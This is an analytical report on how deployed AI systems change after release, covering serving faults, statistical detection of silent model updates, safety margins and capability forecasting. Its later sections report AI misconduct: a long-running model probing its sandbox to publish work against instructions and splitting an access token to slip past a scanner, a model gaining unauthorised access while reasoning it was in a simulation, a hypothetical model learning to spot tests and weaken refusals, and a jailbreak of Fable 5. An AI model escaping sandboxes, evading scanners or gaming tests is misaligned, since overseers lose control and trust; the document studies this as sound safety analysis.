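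Quality can also fall when nobody means to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that serve Claude. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that three changes to products built on the models also lowered quality in the spring of 2026.

| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Routing sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September 2025, depending on the platform |
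| Misconfigured servers produced stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of the next token | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025 |
| Claude Code used less reasoning effort by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| The system prompt set strict length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

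The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and two days later the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few people had persistent problems while others noticed nothing.

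The compiler fault shows how numerical precision can affect a model's output. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but Google's chips could use 32 bits for some steps. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token was excluded. Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025, it corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

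Users complained in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its benchmarks had missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems customers use.

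The 2026 problems arose in Claude Code and two related products and did not affect requests sent directly to the API. Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. It told users about the change in the product, but most kept the new default, which reduced their inference budget *b*.

The second problem came from a bug. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later step, so Claude increasingly worked without a record of why it was doing things. A scaffold that discarded reasoning had similarly lowered OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. The third change was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later ran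 a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, and found a 3% drop on one test.

All six episodes made the models look less capable. Someone who assessed Claude during one of them would have underestimated what it could do after the repair. The repair would have looked like capability growth even though the weights had not changed.

### Detecting a change from outside

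The obvious way to detect changes is to keep asking a model the same questions. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. The difficulty is cost. Another project, DailyBench, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, at about $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. Outsiders also have to allow for randomness in the answers. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version their questions twice, the answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

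Statistical methods compare whole samples of answers. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to text collected at different times. The most thorough early method is by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They treat a model as a probability distribution over possible answers to a set of prompts. Let *P* be the reference distribution, for example from weights that a developer has published, and *Q* the distribution at the endpoint. The test asks whether *P* = *Q*, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

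MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers from *P*, *z* and *z′* are two answers from *Q*, and E is the average over all pairs. The function *k* counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If the two models are identical, answers from different models resemble each other as much as answers from the same model do, so the distance is zero.

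Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and after an update it answers "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from the old version match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the new version match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An old and a new answer match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The distance is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

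To check whether chance could explain the measured distance, a tester can mix the two samples, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance for each split. If few random splits produce a distance as large as the measured one, the endpoints probably differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

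In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies serving Meta's openly available Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say the company did not see the results before publication.

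### Cheaper methods and what they found

Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, which reveal more than the chosen token does. In the 2025 tracking study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to an endpoint, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities. If *āᵢ* is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier sample, *b̄ᵢ* is its average in the later one, and *n* is the number of tokens seen, their test statistic is

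*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|.

The method averages the values because they fluctuate even when the model stays the same, for instance when different requests share a server. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints in a combined 42.8 years of observation, an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and 0.4 at xAI. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none in a combined 6.9 years, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

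These figures are estimates with errors in both directions. The researchers counted only large, abrupt shifts, so they probably missed smaller ones. They also counted changes in infrastructure, and at least one case was probably a superficial change in how the system displayed tokens. No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

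The method also depends on what providers allow. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the tokens themselves. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. The temperature *T* is a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses when it picks a token. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by *δ*, the ratio of their probabilities is

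*p*₁/*p*₂ = e^(*δ*/*T*).

With *δ* = 0.01 and a temperature of 1, the ratio is 1.01, and both tokens appear about equally often. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is about 22,000, and the model almost always picks the first. A few short answers therefore reveal a tiny change in the weights that breaks a tie.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, a detection confirmed by the provider's own record. At that rate, each endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year. This is well above the 2025 rate, but the endpoints and the detection method were different, so the gap doesn't mean that silent updates are becoming more common.

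Such data cannot provide a complete count. The trackers cover only some endpoints, mostly for openly available models, and cannot show which changes a provider announced. They also miss product changes that do not affect the API, such as those to Claude Code in 2026.

### Changed outputs and dangerous capabilities

Testers who detect a change learn little about whether the model's capability has changed. When Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a coding test, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (*R*² = 0.392). Two models can be equally bad at a task while giving different wrong answers. A tester who sends a model the letter "x" might detect that it has been fine-tuned, but the reply would look much the same to them whether the new training material was about customer service or virology.

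Tests can also miss a substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test by Gao and colleagues to companies that resell access to other developers' models, and warns that passing it does not certify that a company serves the right model, since the test covers only the answers sampled. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses ways a provider could hide a substitution, such as recognising benchmark questions or replacing the model for only a random share of requests.

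Random substitution is especially hard to detect. If a provider sends a share *ε* of requests to a different model *R*, the distribution at the endpoint is *Q* = (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εR*, and the distance becomes

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = *ε*² MMD(*P*, *R*).

Replacing the model for 10% of requests therefore produces only 1% of the distance that a full replacement would. The routing fault at Anthropic was an accident, but it affected 0.8% of requests at first, so it too would have been hard to find.

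Small additions to a model can also go undetected. In the 2025 study, every method had trouble detecting LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. LoRA altered the model far less than ordinary fine-tuning did. After 256 steps of LoRA, one small model's weights had moved about as far as after a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. How far the weights move is a poor guide to what the model has learned, so a hard-to-detect update could still matter for safety.

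Finding out whether a dangerous capability has changed requires repeating the original tests for it. Outsiders would struggle to do this because the public version of a model may refuse the questions, and the developer keeps the helpful-only version that testers use. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap monitoring as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation, which seems its most realistic role.

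### What providers promise

Unless the law requires providers to report changes, users depend on what providers volunteer. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates covers the models in ChatGPT. After the problems in 2026, Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and more gradually introduce changes that might reduce intelligence. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Outsiders still have no way to confirm that a company has announced every change.

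Many APIs offer pinned versions, but the provider can still change the servers and software that run a pinned model. Anthropic's 2025 faults affected particular named models without any new release. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends that companies building on a model test each update themselves and block any that fails. This works when the provider offers a choice of versions, but not when it changes the system behind an existing endpoint. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that, after such a change, the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use.

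Pinning a model version also works only until the provider retires it. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), trackers report that the typical life of a model has shortened from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1, o4-mini and several other models to shut down on a single day, 23 October 2026. Providers announce retirements because every request to the model fails afterwards. But once a closed model is retired, outsiders can no longer run it beside its successor, so they lose the comparison they would need to tell whether an improvement came from a better model or a better scaffold.

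## When does a risk judgment made at release stop holding?

A risk judgment made at release stops holding when a change to the model, announced or not, takes the system past what the developer considered safe. How long that takes depends on how far below the dangerous level the model scored, how much capability its testers missed and how quickly the deployed system improves. In one invented example, the judgment holds for eight months, or four if the testers saw only half of the model's capability. In the best-documented cases from 2026, companies and the US government revised their judgments because people discovered behaviour, or ways around safeguards, that earlier tests had missed. Nobody has shown that a model in these cases became more dangerous by improving in use.

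### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose testers measure a capability that can double in a meaningful sense, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The model scores a factor *k* below the level its developer considers dangerous, so *k* expresses the safety margin as a ratio. If the deployed system's capability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. It reaches the dangerous level when that factor equals *k*, so the judgment lasts

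*t* = *D* log₂ *k* months.

Testers may also have missed some of what the model could do on release day. If its true capability was *e* times what they measured, only a factor of *k*/*e* is left, and the judgment lasts

*t* = *D* log₂(*k*/*e*) months.

Suppose the dangerous level is four times the measured capability (*k* = 4) and capability doubles every four months (*D* = 4). If the testers missed nothing (*e* = 1), the model reaches the dangerous level after two doublings, so the judgment holds for eight months. If the model could really do twice what they measured (*e* = 2), one doubling is enough, and the judgment holds for four months. If it could do four times as much (*e* = 4), the judgment was already wrong on release day. Doubling the margin *k* extends the judgment by only *D* months.

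Testers can easily miss a capability increase large enough to exceed a safety margin. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, raising the token limit alone increased the length of cyber tasks that one model could complete about sixfold. A fourfold margin based on results at the lower limit would not have covered that increase.

No one has published a measurement of *D* for any single released model. Published doubling times usually come from comparing the best models available at different dates, so they include the effect of newly trained models. To measure *D*, someone would have to test one product repeatedly after its release, each time with the weights, scaffold and token budget available to customers at that point.

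Improvement may also come in jumps, and then the judgment stops holding when the combined gain exceeds *k*/*e*. For example, a new scaffold might double the length of task a model can complete, and a larger token budget might triple it. If the two effects multiply, the gain is sixfold, which exceeds a fourfold margin as soon as a customer uses both. If both help with the same part of the work, the combined gain may be small enough to stay within the margin.

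The formula applies only when the developer considers a model safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. A developer may instead release a model that has the capability, expecting safeguards to block harmful requests or expecting the model not to cause harm on its own initiative. That judgment can stop holding even if the model's capability doesn't change.

### The safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues, who surveyed post-training enhancements in 2023, recommend two ways to make a capability judgment last longer. Testers should use the best enhancements available at the time, which brings *e* closer to 1. Developers should also leave a safety buffer for better enhancements invented later, by applying protective measures, such as restricting access, at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. A model that has not triggered those measures can then gain from a new tool or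 scaffold and still be safe.

They do not say how large the buffer should be. Under the formula, a judgment that has to last *H* months needs a margin of at least

*k* = *e* × 2^(*H*/*D*).

For a full year, with *D* = 4 and *e* = 2, that is 2 × 2³ = 16. The developer would have to restrict any model measured at more than one-sixteenth of the dangerous level, including many that would never have become dangerous.

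Few tests have a scale on which one-sixteenth is meaningful, so in practice developers can make a test easier to pass. Anthropic did this in 2023 by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considering the threshold met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on five of ten tasks, and never on the other five, would have met the threshold with an average success rate of 5%.

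This rule is less cautious than it looks. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can recognise a correct result and tries 22 times has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Some of the apparent buffer therefore covers things a patient user can already do, and the percentages don't show how much is left for future improvements.

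Davidson and colleagues think the buffer can be smaller if developers monitor how people use the model. A developer can analyse what customers send through its API and what the model returns. If someone builds a risky enhancement, the developer can then restrict features or limit how often a customer can use the model. But if the developer has published the weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, and only the buffer protects against what they add.

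### A hypothetical model that learns in use

A buffer is harder to size for a model whose weights keep changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an assessment of such a model becomes less valid over time, because every interaction may slightly change what the model knows and how it behaves. The Initiative's example of such a model is hypothetical, and it expects continual learning at scale to be far off by the standards of AI forecasts.

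In pre-release tests, the hypothetical assistant CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months, and the Initiative imagines three ways the test results could stop applying to it.

- **Capability drift.** CodeBot becomes better at exploiting software by learning from security researchers' legitimate conversations.
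- **Weakened refusals.** CodeBot learns from users' satisfaction that it should give way more often when they object to a refusal.
- **Learned recognition of tests.** CodeBot picks up the signs of an evaluation, such as formal wording and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously when it sees them.

Only capability drift uses up the margin in the way the formula describes. A model's refusals can weaken without the model gaining any new skill. For example, if the model is trained on user satisfaction, it is rewarded for giving an attacker what he wants. A similar but milder problem occurred with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when a reward based on users' ratings helped make the model flatter people.

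A model learning to recognize tests causes the most difficulty for an assessor, because it increases *e* in every later test. A developer that retested CodeBot after six months might get a reassuring result because the model had learned what tests look like. Testing more often could make this worse. The Initiative warns that if the model also learns from its evaluations, it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer.

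The argument is sound but incomplete, and the Initiative overstates how long assessments of models with fixed weights stay valid. It holds that an assessment of a frozen model is valid until the next update. But better scaffolds and larger token budgets can make the system people use more capable without changing the weights, so the assessment may no longer apply to that system. There is also no data from which to estimate an assessment's half-life. Cursor's Composer is the nearest real example, but its harmful behaviors came from specific gaps in the reward that engineers could repair, which does not much resemble the steady decay a half-life implies.

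### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI allowed its own staff limited, monitored use of the model, then paused access because it did things that the existing tests had not revealed.

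In one case, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to cut it off from the outside world, and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries.

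In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model stated its purpose openly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

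OpenAI does not report that the model improved between the tests and these incidents. The first assessment had missed something. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a barrier, but this one kept trying. Tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may end before persistence becomes a problem. A model can also take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together do something nobody would have approved.

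The company then wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

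This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no numbers, and "low severity" partly reflects luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Claude Fable 5 case also concerned risk, though the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them. The underlying model had no capability margin left in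 cybersecurity, so the decision to release Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic, government testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks without finding a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous capabilities at once.

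The technique came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write exploit code. The government said the technique gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos, according to Gold's CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic rejects this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

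Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had blocked as a precaution. If the company's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. A bypass that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on harder ones, and the examples in the report were not enough to tell whether this one would.

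People had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that the testers had not closed, but the model itself had not improved in three days. Whether this overturned the judgment made at release depends on who made it. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a narrow jailbreak did not contradict its position. The government had let the release go ahead but then withdrew its consent.

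Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", according to a letter quoted in iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

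The dispute was hard to resolve partly because developers and governments have no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that has four criteria. The first two, how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with, measure what an attacker gains. The other two, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find, measure how soon it could cause harm. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion by Anthropic's account and high by the government's, so they would need shared tests as well as a shared scale.

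### Evidence that arrived late

Anthropic also revised a judgment about its models' conduct. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) rated the models' alignment risk "very low". Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. In August, the company raised its broader estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

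The reason was a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases because an outside company's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, quotes the company's account of Mythos 5's reasoning in one case. The model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Mythos 5 behaved worse because it mistook the real world for a test, which is nearly the reverse of the Oxford scenario, where a model behaves better because it recognises a test.

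Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. If every run carried that risk, a developer that watched 1,000 similar runs before release would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing an incident. The estimate is rough, since the search may have missed some incidents and some test environments offered more opportunity for them than others. But a careful assessment can easily miss a behaviour this rare, and the behaviour can still occur several times once people run a model on a large scale.

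The models had not changed here either. The Casar letter points out that the first of the three incidents happened in April and that nobody noticed it for about three months. Including the January incident, at least two of the four had happened before Anthropic published its June rating, and the evidence was already in its transcripts.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic still thinks its arguments probably support a "very low" rating and interprets the higher rating as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. That distinction is too sharp. The incidents may reveal little about how often Claude would cause serious harm in ordinary use, but they are new evidence of how much Anthropic's tests can miss, and the original rating relied on those tests.

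The same report shows how a rating can become less certain without changing. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated AI research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best tests of that capability had saturated. Once a model scores near the top of a test, the test can no longer measure how much further the model's capability extends, so nobody can use it to estimate *k*.

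### Can a developer keep its judgment up to date?

A developer can test a model again whenever it changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts retesting for separate, numbered updates, and for continually learning models it suggests automatic retesting once a model drifts too far from its assessed state. Retesting works well when updates are rare and deliberate, but it is harder when a developer replaces checkpoints as quickly as Cursor does. It also doesn't address scaffolds that customers write.

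OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem with its long-running model, so repeating them would not have helped. The company had to write new tests based on what went wrong in use, and it found that when the model did better on them, it also behaved more safely once deployed.

Another reply is that safeguards improve too. Suppose better defences raise the level of capability that counts as dangerous, doubling it every *F* months. If *F* is longer than *D*, capability still catches up, but more slowly, and the judgment lasts

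*t* = log₂(*k*/*e*) / (1/*D* − 1/*F*) months.

With *k* = 4, *e* = 2, *D* = 4 and *F* = 8, the judgment lasts eight months instead of four. If defences improve at least as fast as capability, so that *F* is no longer than *D*, the judgment never expires. Anthropic seems to have had this race between capability and defences in mind in its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview. It called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low.

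Anthropic built the new Fable 5 classifier in under three weeks, which supports this reply. But safeguards usually weaken or strengthen suddenly. One jailbreak can undo months of work in an afternoon, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot add a classifier to the copies other people run.

An improved safeguard may not lower the risk. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August, it retrained the biology classifier to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones more precisely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the change, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Doctors and students get more useful answers, and Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful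 and professional research requests. Anthropic considers the risk acceptable but does not claim that the update made the product safer.

Experience after release can also lower a risk estimate. If people use a model *n* times without a serious incident, and each use carries the same independent risk, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. At a rate of 3/*n*, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents. After 10,000 uses, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which testers could rarely establish before release. OpenAI used a less formal version of this reasoning when it cited several weeks without serious circumvention.

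The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. If a developer detects only a share *q* of incidents, the limit rises to 3/(*qn*), so at a detection rate of one in ten, the same 10,000 uses with no detected incident rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000. Those uses are also weak evidence about a new scaffold, or about an attacker who has not yet tried. Detection can fail for a long time. rud.is reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

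## What happens to forecasts when models improve after release?

Most forecasts of AI capability extend a line through the scores of past models, plotting each model at its release date. If models keep improving after release, the line leaves out part of what they can do, and the forecast date may be too late. For gains of a few points, the error is a few months. Changing a test or its analysis can shift a forecast by about as much, even if the models stay the same. A model that learned quickly from its own use could disrupt the trend altogether, and people disagree about when such a model will arrive. These errors also affect regulation, because companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to forecast when their models will reach higher levels of risk.

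### Level errors and slope errors

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI selected the 17 that had the highest score when they came out and fitted a trend to them. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated the recent rate at 14 points a year. On the version of the index used for that estimate, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 36 points higher than GPT-4 (March 2023).

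Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a level 45 points above today's best model. At *b* = 15 points a year, the answer is three years. Now suppose that models also gain points after release through better scaffolds, larger token budgets or updates. A model released *t* years from now will eventually score

*F*(*t*) = *bt* + *g*(*t*)

points above today's release score, where *g*(*t*) is its gain after release. The gains in these examples are hypothetical, since nobody has measured them on this index.

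If every model gains the same 3 points after release, the forecaster's line has the right slope but is 3 points too low. A model then needs only 42 points at release to reach the target eventually, and such a model comes out after 42/15 = 2.8 years. The forecast date is too late by *g*/*b* = 0.2 years, or 2.4 months.

If later models gain more after release than earlier ones, the forecast's slope is wrong too. Suppose the gain is zero today and grows by 3 points a year, so that *g*(*t*) = 3*t*. Eventual scores then rise by 18 points a year instead of 15, and the 45 points take 2.5 years instead of 3. The error grows with the distance to the target, so the forecast for a target 90 points away would be a year late.

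| Hypothetical gain after release | Eventual scores rise by | Release of the first model that reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points a year | After 3 years |
| 3 points for every model | 15 points a year | After 2.8 years |
| Zero today, growing by 3 points a year | 18 points a year | After 2.5 years |

Some evidence suggests that gains after release will grow. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally make better use of large token budgets, and Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. But gains could also shrink as developers get better at elicitation before release. The trend would then be too steep, at least until there was little left to gain.

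A slope error of this size would be hard to notice. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the recent rate runs from 13 to 18 points a year, so gaining the 45 points could take from 2.5 to about 3.5 years. Adding more models would narrow that interval but would not remove the bias if Epoch AI recorded them all at their release-day capability.

The timing of the gains also matters. In the example with constant gains, the model released after 2.8 years still needs 3 more points to reach the target. If gaining them takes longer than 2.4 months, a newer model reaches the target first, because new models by then score 45 points on release. Slow gains therefore may not change when AI first reaches a dangerous level. They still matter to whoever approves the earlier model's release, because that model is below the dangerous level at approval and crosses it later.

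A trend can also include gains from techniques that were first applied to finished models. Step-by-step reasoning started as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it by default. Epoch AI notes that the faster growth since 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of these reasoning models. Adding the full benefit of step-by-step prompting to the recent trend would count part of that benefit twice.

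### How large are the gains?

Epoch AI's September data include several models that developers updated under the same name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose by 4.3 points between June and October 2024, and DeepSeek-R1's by about 2 points between January and May 2025. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points in six months, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4.3 points below the March version. The margins of error overlap wherever Epoch AI gives them for both versions. A change of 3 points therefore seems realistic, but there is no sign in these data that the gains are growing.

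They also do not measure the error in the trend. Each of these versions has its own entry and release date, so the trend includes any that set a record. The trend excludes improvements that get no new entry, such as a better scaffold, a larger token budget or an unannounced update.

Eli and Joel tried to forecast some of those missing gains as part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment. They extended Davidson and colleagues' analysis to study how the compute-equivalent gain grows over time. They were especially interested in models with published or stolen weights, because systems built on those weights become more capable as enhancements accumulate.

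They describe the growth rates as very rough and admit the work contains a lot of guesswork, some of it poorly justified. They published it as background for experiments they hoped to run, and to get feedback. The framework is useful for forecasting, but it does not provide a reliable value for *g*(*t*).

The biggest unknown is how enhancements combine. Suppose that ten times the training compute adds 10 points to the index. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of *G* would then be worth 10 log₁₀ *G* points, so a gain of 5 would be worth about 7 points. Two enhancements with gains of 5 would be worth 14 points together if their gains multiply, but only 7 if the second repeats what the first does. On a trend of 15 points a year, the level error would be about 11 months in the first case and less than 6 in the second.

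Eli and Joel also could not say how well an average over many tasks predicts gains in dangerous capabilities. A web browser might help a model a lot with general questions but hardly at all with breaking into a network.

### When the test changes instead of the model

A forecaster who looks for growth after release can also find growth that never happened. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures capability by time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

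In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new version of the measurement. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, and moved its tests to different software. It also ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, which helps to separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software.

| Reading of Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
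|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old software | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes |
| Old tasks, new software | 270 minutes | 106 to 1,258 minutes |
| New tasks, new software | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance. But someone who saw only the first and last estimates, published about six weeks apart, could conclude that Opus 4.5's horizon had grown by 11%. At that pace, it would double in about nine months. A forecaster could easily mistake that figure for the doubling time *D* of a released system, which nobody has measured.

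The new tasks affected the trend more than they affected Opus 4.5. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. Going from a horizon of 320 minutes to a month of human work, or about 160 hours, requires a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings. That would take about 27 months at the old rate and about 21 at the new one, a difference similar to the one produced by the hypothetical slope error on Epoch AI's index.

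METR considers the new set of tasks better overall, so the shorter forecast may be more accurate. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. The two trends are also based on different sets of models, because METR retested only 14 of the original 33.

### METR's correction of March 2026

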